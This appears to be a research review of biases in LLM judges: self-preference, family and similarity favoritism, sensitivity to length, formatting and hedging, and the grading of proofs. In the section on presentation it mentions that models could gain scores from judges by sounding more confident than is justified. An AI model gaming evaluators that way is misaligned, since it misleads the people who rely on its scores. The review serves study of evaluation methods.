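Each judge compared pairs of right and wrong answers, with every pair shown in both orders, for a total of 24 trials. GPT-4o chose the right answer in 96% of trials, Llama 3 70B in 75%, Llama 3 8B in 58% and GPT-3.5 in 46%. Auto-J, a 13-billion-parameter model trained as a judge, chose it in 21% (5 of 24).

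The ranking suggests that weaker judges are more easily swayed by familiar answers. However, 24 trials is a very small sample, and Park and colleagues chose or wrote the examples by hand, partly from cases that had already misled judges. Most of the weaker judges also did badly on the benchmark's other biases, so they may not have a particular problem with familiar knowledge.

### Which studies hold correctness fixed

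| Study | What the judges or raters compared | Is correctness held fixed? |
|---|---|---|
| Stureborg and colleagues | Summaries of varying quality | No |
| Wataoka and colleagues | Chat answers of varying quality | No |
| Nik Khah and Bahreini | Short stories | No, since stories have no correct answer |
| Zhou, Luo and colleagues | A correct and a wrong answer, often in different languages | Known, but different within each pair |
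| Roy and colleagues | An unusual correct image and a typical wrong one | Known, but different within each pair |
| Park and colleagues | A correct answer and a familiar wrong one | Known, but different within each pair |
| Zhang and colleagues | Answers with equal correctness ratings | Yes, as far as the ratings are accurate |

When a judge chose a familiar wrong answer over a correct one, it may have missed the mistake rather than preferred the familiar text. Only Zhang and colleagues compared answers that were about equally correct, and their raters were people. None of these studies had a language model judge two correct answers to the same question that differed only in how predictable they were.

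## Why do judges favor their own answers and those of similar models?

Judges favor their own answers mainly because they judge them with the same knowledge they used to write them. The preference is deserved when that knowledge is right, but when it is wrong, the judge often can't tell that another answer is better. Some judges, especially larger ones, also favor their own wrong answers over equally wrong answers from other models. Judges also give higher scores to models that tend to make the same mistakes they do, so a stronger model can lose points just because it disagrees with the judge.

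### When a judge is right to prefer itself

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng, 2024) reported that models preferred their own summaries of news articles. Models that were better at recognizing their own text had a stronger preference for it, which suggests that judges identify their own writing and reward it. But a summary has no single correct version, so the judges' own summaries may also have been better.

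*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) separated these explanations by using tasks with verifiable answers: competition mathematics, multiple-choice questions from MMLU and short programs. Eleven judges with 3 to 72 billion parameters compared their own answers with those of seven other models, judging each pair in both orders.

The judges that solved more of the tasks chose their own answers more often, with correlations of 0.77 to 0.82. They were also more accurate judges, so much of this preference was justified. In mathematics, when only one of the two answers was right and Qwen 2.5 72B chose its own, that choice was correct 97% of the time. But when its own answer was the wrong one, Qwen still chose it 86% of the time.

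Both figures can be high because the model's answer was seldom the wrong one. Suppose a judge's own answer is right in 96 of 100 such comparisons, and the judge chooses it every time. In the other four, the judge chooses its own wrong answer 86% of the time, or 3.4 times on average. About 97% of its votes for itself then go to correct answers.

A weaker judge has many more chances to wrongly prefer its own answer when the generator is stronger. Suppose the judge's answer is wrong and the generator's is right in 70 of 100 comparisons. If the judge chooses its own answer in half of those 70, it rejects 35 correct answers. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that weaker models tended to choose their own wrong answers less often than stronger models did, but this does little to help a generator that is usually right.

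### Would any wrong answer have done as well?

A judge that chooses its own wrong answer over a correct one may simply be unable to detect the mistake. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question, while keeping the correct answer the same.

Let s(A, R) be the probability that the judge votes for answer A over the correct answer R. The self-preference that remains after the control is

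average of [s(judge's wrong answer, R) − s(other model's wrong answer, R)],

taken over questions that both the judge and the other model got wrong. If the judge is equally likely to vote for either wrong answer, the difference is zero, however many mistakes it makes. Here are the results for two judges on MMLU:

| Judge | Votes for its own wrong answer | Votes for another model's wrong answer | Difference |
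|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35.5% | 35.2% | +0.3 points |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 62.0% | 42.7% | +19.3 points |

Llama often failed to choose the correct answer, but it made no difference whether the wrong answer was its own. Qwen favored its own answers.

Across 50 combinations of judge and task, the control reduced measured self-preference by an average of 89.6%. About half the results remained statistically significant. The average includes reductions of more than 100%, where judges preferred other models' wrong answers to their own, so it doesn't mean that each judge kept about a tenth of its original bias.

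Roytburg and colleagues also retested the original claim about news summaries. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 chose other models' inferior summaries 18 to 23 points more often than their own inferior ones, the opposite of self-preference. This is weaker evidence than the results on verifiable tasks, because GPT-5 judged which summaries were inferior. Also, the replacements for GPT-4's summaries came from newer models such as DeepSeek-V3 and may have been better than the originals.

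Which judges look biased depends on the control. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared judges' votes for their own answers with the verdicts of three strong models. On open-ended requests, with Llama 3.1 70B as the opponent, Qwen 2.5 0.5B overstated its own win rate by 41.7 points, while the 14B version overstated its own by only 2.1. Small models therefore seemed to be the most biased.

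Roytburg and colleagues reused these data and found that the 0.5B model voted for its own inferior answers 49.8% of the time and for other models' inferior answers 50.0% of the time, so it was effectively guessing. A model that loses nearly every comparison but votes for itself half the time will seem to have a strong self-preference. Qwen 2.5 32B voted for its own inferior answers only 22.3% of the time, but this was 11.9 percentage points more often than it voted for other models' inferior answers.

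A similar division appears on MMLU when GPT-4o gave the correct answer. The five judges with fewer than 10 billion parameters gave their own wrong answers 23 to 49% of the vote, but no more than they gave other models' wrong answers. All six larger judges gave their own wrong answers a larger share than other models' wrong answers, by 2 to 24 percentage points. The small judges therefore rejected many correct answers from a stronger model without favoring their own. Some of these comparisons involve few questions, so the exact differences are uncertain.

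### Do judges recognize their own work?

Self-preference also occurs when a judge sees one answer at a time. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) gave 12 judges an answer and a single criterion, and asked whether the answer met it. On IFEval the criteria were instructions such as "no commas", and on LiveCodeBench they were tests that a program had to pass. Software could check both, so the correct verdicts were known.

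The study measured how often a judge wrongly accepted failures in its own answers, and divided this by its average rate for answers from unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-5 wrongly accepted 38% of its own failed tests and 1.9% of other models', a ratio of about 20.

GPT-5's mistakes may be harder to spot, since it was the best of the tested models at writing the programs. Pombal and colleagues therefore compared GPT-5 with one strong model at a time, using only tests that both had failed. The ratio was still 5 to 12. But two models can fail the same test for different reasons, so this comparison does not rule out that the ratio arose because GPT-5 misread the problems in the same way when writing the programs and when judging them.

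Most other judges had far smaller ratios. On IFEval, nearly all the ratios were only slightly above 1, and few differed from 1 by more than chance. HealthBench is a set of medical conversations for which a panel of models supplied the reference verdicts. On it, two Llama 4 judges were stricter with their own answers, with ratios of 0.71 and 0.80, while GPT-5 gave its own answers a bonus of about 4 points out of 100, after adjustment for how generous it was overall.

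Pombal and colleagues then tested whether predictability explains the preference. For each of nine open judges, they looked at the most predictable quarter of all the models' answers, measured by perplexity. If judges favored their own answers only because they were predictable, the preference should mostly disappear there. The ratio was still 1.48 on LiveCodeBench and 1.03 on HealthBench, but it was 0.94 on IFEval, meaning no self-preference.

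Predictability may still explain part of the bias, because a quarter of all answers is a broad group and a judge's own answers could be the most predictable ones in it. The judges' own answers also rarely fell in the other three quarters, so the ratios there are unreliable.

The nine judges also guessed whether each answer was their own. Their self-preference was stronger for the answers they recognized:

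| Benchmark | Ratio for recognized answers | Ratio for unrecognized answers |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | 1.88 | 0.72 |
| IFEval | 1.16 | 1.09 |
| HealthBench | 1.01 | 0.78 |

This fits the idea that recognition causes self-preference, but a judge might also be more likely to claim an answer as its own because the answer looks right. It would then accept more of the failures among the answers it "recognized" even if recognition had no effect on its verdicts.

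These ratios measure only false acceptances, so they don't show whether the judges rejected other models' correct answers more often than their own. When a judge grades each answer separately, accepting its own wrong answers raises its own score, which can lower a stronger model's rank but not that model's score.

### Favoring students and relatives

Judges can favor answers that they did not write. Developers often train a new model on an older model's answers, and the new model may pick up the older one's style. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether judges favor models trained on the judges' own answers.

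GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered 30,000 prompts. The researchers trained a separate copy of a small model, the "student", on each "teacher" model's answers, then had the three teachers compare the students. For each pair of teachers, they compared a student's win rate under its own teacher with its average win rate under both. The bias score is the percentage by which the first exceeds the second. If each teacher gave its own student 60% of the wins and the other teacher's student 40%, each student's average would be 50% and the score would be 20%.

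| Teachers, who also acted as judges | Mistral 7B students | Qwen 2.5 14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

Both teachers judged the same answers, so differences in the students' quality cannot explain why the teachers' verdicts differed. But the experiment can't show which teacher was right, since the questions had no answer key.

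The effect was larger when the judge was more closely related to the teacher. With the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini, it was 23.6% when the judge was the teacher itself, 8.9% when it came from the same series of models, and 2.8% when it came from the same family but another series. The judges had difficulty recognizing their students' answers, so favoritism does not seem to require recognition. Judges favored the smallest students most, and Li and colleagues suggest that these students had mostly learned surface features such as format.

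*Who Judges Matters* measured favoritism within four families: Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi. Each judge saw answers from another model in its family, but never its own. The difference between a judge's support for its own family and its support for other families largely reflected the quality of the answers. By that measure, Qwen had a bias of 16 points and Yi had almost none, but Qwen's answers were the best of the four and Yi's were the worst.

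The study instead compared different judges' support for the same family. The Qwen judge gave Qwen 62.0% support, while the other judges gave it an average of 54.4%. The Yi judge gave Yi 49.7%, while the others averaged 42.1%. Both judges favored their own family by 7.6 points, and the bias across all four families ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 points. Adjusting for human verdicts on a subset of the answers did not reduce the effect.

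The true preference may be larger. When the researchers switched the order of the two answers, the judges reversed their choice in 55% of pairs. The study counted these pairs as ties, which removes the effect of order but also hides any family preference in them.

### Why similar mistakes lead to higher scores

Models can be similar without belonging to the same family. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity by how much two models agree on multiple-choice questions beyond what their accuracy would predict:

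similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

To find the observed agreement on a question, multiply the two models' probabilities for each option and add the results. Averaging over all questions gives the overall figure. For questions with k options, chance agreement is

a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)/(k − 1),

where a₁ and a₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option. The first term is the chance that both are right, and the second is the chance that both choose the same wrong option. A similarity of 0 means that the models agree as often as two independent models with the same accuracy.

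Suppose a judge and a model are each 60% accurate on questions with four options, and always put all their probability on one option. By chance, they would agree on 0.36 + 0.16/3, or about 41%, of the questions. If they actually agree on 70%, their similarity is 0.49.

Goel and colleagues had nine judges grade answers from 39 models on 8,707 difficult questions. The models answered each question once as multiple choice, to measure similarity and accuracy, and once in free text for the judge to grade. Without seeing the correct answer, the judge decided whether the free-text answer was right. The correlation between the scores a judge gave the models and its similarity to them averaged 0.84. For example, Qwen 2.5 72B marked 71% of Qwen 2.5 7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51% compared with 41%).

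Much of the correlation could arise because capable judges are more similar to capable models, which deserve higher scores. Goel and colleagues therefore calculated partial correlations, which remove the part of both scores and similarity that a model's accuracy predicts. The remaining correlations ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 and were statistically significant for every judge. Similarity influenced small judges more, while accuracy influenced the most capable ones more.

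If a judge accepted only answers that matched its own, a model's score would be its rate of agreement with the judge. That would produce this result even if writing style had no effect on the judge's verdicts.

### What this means for a stronger model

As in the earlier answer-key examples, such a judge can rank a stronger model below a weaker one. This table adds similarity, using the judge that is 60% accurate on questions with four options:

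| Model | True accuracy | Similarity to the judge | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker but similar | 60% | 0.49 | 70% |
| Stronger but independent | 80% | 0 | 51% |

The stronger model agrees with the judge on 48% of the questions because both are right, and on another 3% because both make the same mistake. The weaker model gains points by sharing more of the judge's mistakes.

Real judges are less extreme. Goel and colleagues found that more accurate models received higher scores when similarity was held constant. But real judges still err in the same direction, and similarity had more influence on small judges, which are more likely to be weaker than the generator.

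The studies of families and students suggest that a stronger model loses modestly in head-to-head comparisons when it writes in another style but reaches the answer the judge expects. The loss can be much larger when the judge believes the model's correct answer is wrong.

Goel and colleagues also found that as models get more capable, their mistakes become more similar. A frontier generator and a slightly weaker judge may therefore disagree less, so the judge would reject fewer correct answers. But the judge would also be more likely to share the generator's mistakes and accept its wrong answers.

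### Do mixed panels or longer reasoning help?

Choosing a judge from another family avoids the most direct favoritism, but judges from different families can still share beliefs. Pombal and colleagues tested a panel of five judges from different families that decided by majority vote. On LiveCodeBench, the panel reduced the ratio for GPT-5's answers from 20 to about 4, and it significantly reduced self-preference for four of its five members. On IFEval, where the ratios were already small, the panel made no clear difference.

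The vote worked best where one member had an unusual bias that the others could outvote. It can't correct a mistake that most of the members make. On tests that every generator had failed, the panel's verdicts agreed more than chance would predict, so judges from different families tended to make the same errors.

In *Who Judges Matters*, changing the mix of model families on a judging panel altered 18.5% of pairwise results compared with a balanced panel. *Chain-of-Models* (2026) tested having one model audit another's verdict. Auditors from the judge's own family corrected only part of the damage from misleading cues, such as a stated user preference, and the best auditor from another family varied with the type of cue.

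The evidence is mixed on whether reasoning before a verdict reduces self-preference. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that judges chose their own wrong answers less often when they reasoned first, and less often still if they were models trained to reason at length. Roytburg and colleagues repeated the test of step-by-step reasoning with their control and found no consistent benefit. With reasoning, Qwen 2.5 14B's remaining self-preference rose from −2.8 to 18.4 points in mathematics but fell from 12.9 to 10.3 on MMLU.

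Pombal and colleagues also found no reduction when they increased the reasoning effort of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. From low to high effort, GPT-5's ratio on IFEval went from 1.71 to 1.60 and Claude's went from 1.56 to 1.63. Both changes were well within the margin of error.

Reasoning could still make a judge more accurate without making it more even-handed. If a judge accepts 20% of its own incorrect answers and 10% of other models', and reasoning halves both rates, it still accepts its own at twice the rate. A stronger model would benefit more from a judge that makes fewer mistakes overall than from one that makes as many as before but is equally lenient toward every model.

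Rewriting answers in the same style may reduce the part of the bias that depends on style. Chen, Wang and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both answers in the same lively style. Llama 3.1 8B then overstated its own win rate by 7.2 points, down from 18.7, and the 70B version by 1.4, down from 3.3. The rewriting may also have improved the weaker model's answers, in which case more of its votes for itself would have been deserved.

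Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tried to hold quality fixed by comparing only answers whose average scores from GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro differed by at most 0.25 points out of 10. The answers came from 20 recent models. They measured how often each judge preferred its own answer, minus a baseline from comparisons that did not include its answers. More capable judges were not reliably less biased, and some were more biased.

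Asking the judges to compare answers on several qualities, instead of choosing an overall winner, reduced the bias by an average of 31.5%. This method may help a stronger model when its answer is as good as the judge's but written differently. But if the judge is wrong about the facts, it can still mark the correct answer down for accuracy.

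## How far do length, confidence and formatting sway the verdict?

Presentation alone can change a judge's verdict, and weaker judges are usually the easiest to sway. Judges mark down a stronger model's correct answers when they are terse, hedged or plainly formatted, and mark up its polished answers even when they are wrong. The newest judges no longer reward length in itself, and some give padded answers lower scores. The penalty on hedging matters most, because a model can avoid it by expressing more confidence than is justified.

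### Changing the presentation and keeping the content

To isolate these effects, researchers change an answer's presentation but not its content, then ask the judge again. In *Justice or Prejudice?*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025) automated this method for 12 kinds of bias. In one example, two answers correctly compute a dot product as 11. A language model pads the worse answer with chatty filler, and the judge compares the pair again. If the verdict changes, the padding is the likely cause.

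Judges also sometimes change their verdict when they see exactly the same prompt twice. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, therefore measure

effect = share of verdicts that change with the new presentation − share that change on repetition.

They added padding and citations to the better answer as well as the worse one. A judge biased against padding will look more accurate when the worse answer is padded, so the bias lowers its measured accuracy only when the better answer is padded.

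The weak point of the method is the rewriting, which a language model usually does. Padding can make an answer less clear, which gives the judge some reason to mark it down.

### Length

In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) introduced JudgeBiasBench, which tests 18 judges from 2025 or earlier. They took pairs of answers in which people had preferred one, then rewrote the preferred answer to have less of some feature and the other to have more. The table shows the percentage of each judge's correct verdicts that became wrong.

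| Judge | Worse answer longer | Worse answer better formatted | Worse answer more assertive |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66.0 | 41.1 | 35.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 41.2 | 22.4 | 17.7 |
| o4-mini | 30.5 | 13.7 | 10.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.5 | 17.6 | 11.6 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 8B (Llama), a reward model | 15.5 | 20.4 | 6.3 |
| Kimi K2 | 13.0 | 12.2 | 9.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.2 | 22.1 | 5.9 |

These figures overstate the harm for the stronger judges because they leave out verdicts that changed from wrong to right. Across all 12 biases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed 384 verdicts from right to wrong and 291 from wrong to right, so its accuracy fell by only about 2 points. GPT-3.5 Turbo changed 1,087 from right to wrong and 118 from wrong to right, and its accuracy fell by about 22 points.

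The effect of length also depends on what the extra words are. In tests by Xu, Zeng and colleagues, GPT-4o mini chose the more elaborate of two equally good answers every time, but it penalized obvious filler. Among the 15 judges they tested, the preference for elaboration was strong in several cheap models and mostly weak in frontier ones.

Lukassen and colleagues found that all five judges from late 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, penalized padding, whereas the older GPT-3.5 Turbo had rewarded it. When the better answer was padded, each of the five changed more than 5 in 100 verdicts beyond what repetition would explain, despite an instruction in the prompt to ignore length.

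Reward models have shifted in the same way. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) compared wrong answers to grade-school math problems with correct answers of two lengths, averaging 171 and 477 words. An older reward model favored the long correct answers. Several newer ones, whose developers had tried to remove the preference for length, chose the correct answer less often when it was long. A strong model's correct answer can therefore lose to a short wrong one because it explains every step.

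### Length-controlled scoring

The earlier remedy was to estimate the effect of length and subtract it. Yann Dubois and colleagues did this in 2024 for AlpacaEval, a leaderboard that ranks chat models by their win rate with a model judge. The logic fits in one equation:

P(judge prefers A to B) = σ(quality of A − quality of B + c × (length of A − length of B)).

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, and c is the judge's preference for length. After fitting the equation to many verdicts, the scorer sets the length difference to zero and recalculates the win rate. Suppose model A is exactly as good as its opponent, but its longer answers add 0.85 inside the brackets. A would win 70% of the comparisons before the correction and 50% after it.

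This helps a terse model if the judge likes length, and a wordy one if the judge dislikes it.

### How preference data teaches a taste for polish

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) traced some of these habits to reward models' training data. It studied length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each answer, a language model wrote a version that exaggerated one feature, then rewrote that version without it, so that the same model had rewritten both versions being compared. People judged 100 pairs for each feature.

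The models preferred the version with a list 89.5% of the time and the longer version 60.1% of the time. People mostly preferred the lists too, and reward models disagreed with them on only about 15% of those pairs. They disagreed on over 50% of the pairs for jargon and vagueness.

The researchers then examined 2,500 pairs from the reward models' training data. Annotators had chosen the answer with a list or similar structure 65.5% of the time when only one answer had it, and the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one used it. Some of the structured answers were probably better for other reasons, but a reward model can still learn to reward the structure itself. Even a small learned bonus decides the verdict when two answers are otherwise equal, which may be why a moderate tendency in the data became a strong one in the models.

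Retraining on extra pairs that labeled the exaggerated version as worse helped only partly. Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%.

### What happens when a correct answer sounds unsure

An honest model should say when it is unsure. In *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2024) built a benchmark called EMBER to test whether judges penalize models for doing so. They had GPT-4o add hedges that models often produce, such as "I'm not sure, but", to answers to factual questions. Human annotators checked that the results sounded natural. Each judge had a reference answer and only had to decide whether the model's answer was correct.

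The table shows the results for answers that GPT-4 wrote, 844 of them correct and 156 wrong.

| Judge | Correct answers accepted, plain | Correct answers accepted, hedged | Wrong answers rejected, plain | Wrong answers rejected, hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0% | 47.8% | 46.8% | 87.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.8% | 91.8% | 67.9% | 76.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6% | 77.4% | 85.3% | 89.8% |
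| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5% | 88.5% | 91.7% | 88.5% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 73.7% | 82.1% | 88.6% |

Four of the five judges were stricter with hedged answers, whether the answers were right or wrong. Llama 3 8B rejected more than half of the correct hedged answers, even though it was given the reference. Some hedges, such as "I cannot provide a definitive answer", resemble refusals, so the judges may have treated those responses as non-answers.

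In another test, Llama 3 70B compared GPT-4o's answers with those of the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo. GPT-4o won 58.6% of the comparisons. When the researchers added hedges to GPT-4o's answers without changing the facts, and left GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers alone, GPT-4o won 22.8% and ranked below the weaker model.

This is an extreme case, because a real model would hedge only some of its answers. If GPT-4o had hedged a random fifth of its answers, its win rate would have fallen to about 51%, which would still hide most of its lead.

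### Is it wrong to mark down a hedged answer?

A hedge is some evidence that an answer is wrong. In *Wrong with Confidence*, a 2026 study of how models express uncertainty, hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%. A judge with no other information about two answers should therefore favor the unhedged one. But the evidence is weak, since 75.3% of the wrong answers contained no hedge, and it helps little when the judge has a reference or can check the answer itself.

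Fein and colleagues reasonably propose that a plain correct answer should score highest, followed by a hedged correct answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. Hedging would then lower a model's score a little when its answer is right and raise it when its answer is wrong.

The five reward models they tested did not follow it. All of them scored confident wrong answers higher than hedged wrong ones, and their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". Hedging therefore lowered scores whether the answer was right or wrong. The researchers reduced the bias by finding and removing the direction in each model's internal activations that distinguished hedged from plain answers.

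A confident tone can mislead human judges too. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had crowdworkers judge answers without telling them that the models had been instructed to write either cautiously or authoritatively. The crowdworkers missed more factual errors in the authoritative answers. They also thought the cautious answers contained more errors than ordinary ones, while the researchers' own careful check found fewer. Assertiveness correlated with rated quality at 0.68, though better answers may also have sounded more assertive.

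In the EMBER study, by contrast, hedging barely affected human judges, who were 87.3% accurate on plain answers and 87.0% accurate on hedged ones. They had reference answers and the crowdworkers did not, which probably explains much of the difference.

### Are newer judges fairer to hedged answers?

Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, tested three newer judges on 500 questions about common misconceptions. They rewrote the correct answer in uncertain language and the wrong one in assertive language. Claude Opus 4.6 still chose the correct answer 99.0% of the time, compared with 92.8% for Gemma 4 26B and 92.4% for gpt-oss-120b. Warning the judges about the bias raised the two lower scores to about 96%, so style probably caused some of their errors.

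This result is encouraging, but the questions came from TruthfulQA, a well-known public dataset, and the judges could probably answer most of them correctly. A judge that can do so doesn't need to rely on tone. The result is much less informative about a weaker judge grading a hedged answer that it cannot check.

Recent judges still react to other changes of tone. In Lukassen and colleagues' tests, rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone affected the late-2026 judges about as much as it affected older ones. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) reports that 97% of the verdicts changed by an emotional rewrite went against the rewritten answer.

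Lukassen and colleagues also tested quick-decision models, which return probabilities instead of text and so show how confident each verdict is. In most of the tests, a change of presentation reversed 30% of verdicts given with a probability below 0.6, but only 3% of those above 0.9. Emotional tone and citations on the better answer were exceptions and reversed even confident verdicts.

If other judges behave similarly, presentation will matter most on questions that are hard for the judge. A stronger model's advantage lies mainly in these questions, and a weaker judge may decide them largely by style. This would help strong models that write polished, confident answers, whose mistakes weaker judges already tend to miss, and hurt those that give only a result or admit doubt.

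### When removing the effect of length makes things worse

Correcting for answer length fails when longer answers really are better. Xu, Zeng and colleagues tested it on several collections of answers, each with a trusted ranking. The correction helped when they had made length unrelated to quality. With Llama 3.1 8B as the judge, the share of the five best answers recovered from a pool of 30 rose from 50% to 82%.

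On SummEval, a set of machine-written summaries with human scores, longer summaries tended to be better, and correcting for length lowered the recovery rate for top summaries from 52% to 43%. On Nectar, a set of chat answers where longer answers also tended to be better, the rate fell from 58% to 52%. In simulations, the correction became harmful once the correlation between length and quality passed a threshold between 0.22 and 0.60, depending on the setup.

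A stronger model may write more because it has more correct things to say, and correcting for length would then take away deserved credit. To avoid this, the researchers suggest using a few trusted labels to check whether the correction improves the judge's verdicts before applying it. With 40 labeled pairs, the correction passed this check in 59% of the cases where length was irrelevant to quality, and in none of the cases where length was related to quality.

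### When strict instructions produce ties

A simpler remedy is to tell the judge to ignore presentation. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (Zhao, Wang and Chen, 2026) tested this with citations. When two answers had the same content, GPT-5.5 chose the one with citations 85.8% of the time. Increasingly strict prompts removed the preference, and the judges still chose correct answers over wrong ones at least 93% of the time.

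The harm appeared when both answers were correct but one was better argued. In 100 pairs, the cited answer omitted or weakened a step in its evidence, while the answer without citations was complete. Two annotators both preferred the complete answer in 91 pairs. With a prompt that put correctness first, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the complete answer only 71.5% of the time and declared a tie in the rest. With the strictest prompt, which the researchers meant as a stress test, Claude and DeepSeek V4-Flash chose it 11 to 15% of the time and GPT-5.5 chose it 2% of the time.

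These ties would hide a stronger model's advantage if it lay in better reasoning towards the same final answer.

The researchers recovered most of the lost distinctions by splitting the work into two steps. The judge first converted each answer into a record of its conclusion, reasoning and any missing support, without the citations, and then compared the records. With this method, the three commercial judges chose the better answer 97 to 100% of the time, but it cost more than five times as much as a single verdict. A judge can also make mistakes when it writes the records, and a weaker judge might leave out a step it did not understand.

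## Can judges recognize a correct proof or idea that is new to them?

Most model judges accept the large majority of valid proofs, and their more common mistake is to pass flawed ones. It is unknown whether they mark down a valid proof for taking an unusual route, because the main grading studies do not report standard and unusual proofs separately. Formal proof checkers avoid the problem by verifying every step mechanically. Research ideas have no such check, and a model's judgment of which of two ideas is more novel can depend on one sentence in its prompt.

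### How a valid proof can lose marks

Proofs are a useful test case because a proof can be new to a judge and still be definitely right or wrong. They are also hard to grade, because many proof problems have no final answer to check, and where there is one, a model may reach it by bad reasoning. Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) found in *The Open Proof Corpus* that, on one set of contest problems, OpenAI's o3 lost almost 30% of its accuracy when it had to give a valid proof as well as the right final answer.

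Mathematics contests deal with this through marking schemes, which divide a problem's points among the steps of a solution. Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, tested whether models can grade this way. They collected 145 problems from six contests, had three models each write a proof for every problem, and had experts score the 435 proofs from 0 to 7. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the marking schemes from the official solutions. A judge model then received the problem, the proof and usually the scheme.

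One of the problems describes a polynomial with no repeated roots and asks for a proof that at least one root is not a real number. Its scheme gives:

- 1 point for reducing the problem to a simpler case
- 2 points for a counting argument showing that two related polynomials lack the same power of x
- 2 points for deducing that a third polynomial has two zero coefficients in a row
- 2 points for proving that this cannot happen if all the roots are real and different

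Suppose a model finds a valid proof that never uses the counting argument or the two zero coefficients. A flexible grader accepts steps that serve the same purpose as the listed ones and gives the proof 7, while a literal grader finds the last three listed steps missing and gives it at most 1.

The schemes favor the official solution. Gemini could list separate sets of steps for different approaches, but it worked from the official solution and was told to treat that solution as authoritative. Two experts rated nearly all the schemes in one trial as good, but noticed that partial credit usually followed the official solution's steps. On one problem, the contest's own scheme gave credit for any bound a student could justify, and more for stronger bounds. Gemini's scheme gave credit for progress along the official argument, so a student who proved a weaker bound by another method could get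 nothing for it.

### Strict or flexible instructions

Ma and colleagues gave three judges the same schemes and official solutions but varied the instructions. The flexible instructions allowed the judge to match a valid alternative to equivalent steps in the scheme, while the strict ones required it to follow the scheme and penalize any deviation. In the table, the average error is the distance from the experts' score in points out of 7, and a positive bias means the judge was too generous overall.

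| Judge | Average error, flexible | Average error, strict | Bias, flexible | Bias, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.96 | 1.10 | −0.01 | −0.30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.34 | 1.23 | +0.63 | +0.32 |
| o4-mini | 1.37 | 1.27 | +0.76 | +0.40 |

Strictness lowered the average score each judge gave by about a third of a point. This made o3 less accurate, because its scores had been about right, and improved the other two, which had been too generous. The researchers conclude that stronger judges can apply a scheme flexibly, while weaker ones need firmer rules.

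However, a judge's average score can move closer to the correct average even if the judge takes points from proofs that deserved them. When they graded strictly, all three judges became worse at ranking proofs of the same problem. Strict grading may have penalized some good proofs for taking a different route, but the study did not check which proofs lost points.

A strict prompt can also improve how a small judge ranks solutions. In *QED-Nano*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) tested five prompts for GPT-OSS-20B, an open model with 20 billion parameters, as a grader for training another model to write proofs. They compared its scores with human grades for 438 solutions to 22 problems, after subtracting each problem's average so that general leniency or harshness would not count. The average error was 1.21 with a strict version of Ma and colleagues' prompt and 1.43 with the flexible version.

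Qu and colleagues describe the strict prompt they chose for training as one that rejects solutions that deviate from the scheme, although the version they printed keeps the instruction to give points for a different but valid method. It also has the judge automatically penalize any proof that omits a step in the scheme. These instructions conflict when a valid proof does not need the omitted step. If a stronger model finds such a proof, it avoids the penalty only if the 20-billion-parameter judge puts the first instruction ahead of the second.

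### What harsh grading looks like

ProofGrader, the best judge in the study by Ma and colleagues, takes the median score from five runs of o3, each given the official solution, the marking scheme and flexible instructions. It erred in both directions about equally often, scoring 10.8% of the proofs more than a point too high and 12.2% more than a point too low.

To find out why, the researchers read 50 proofs on which at least two of the five runs had missed the experts' score by two points or more. They describe three kinds of harsh grading:

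- The model tried something wrong, started again and found a valid proof. The experts graded the final argument, but ProofGrader also counted the abandoned attempt and sometimes gave almost no points.
- A single mistake cost points twice, once because the proof missed a step in the scheme and again as a general deduction for a major error.
- The proof left out a trivial step or contained a small slip, and ProofGrader treated everything that depended on it as unproven.

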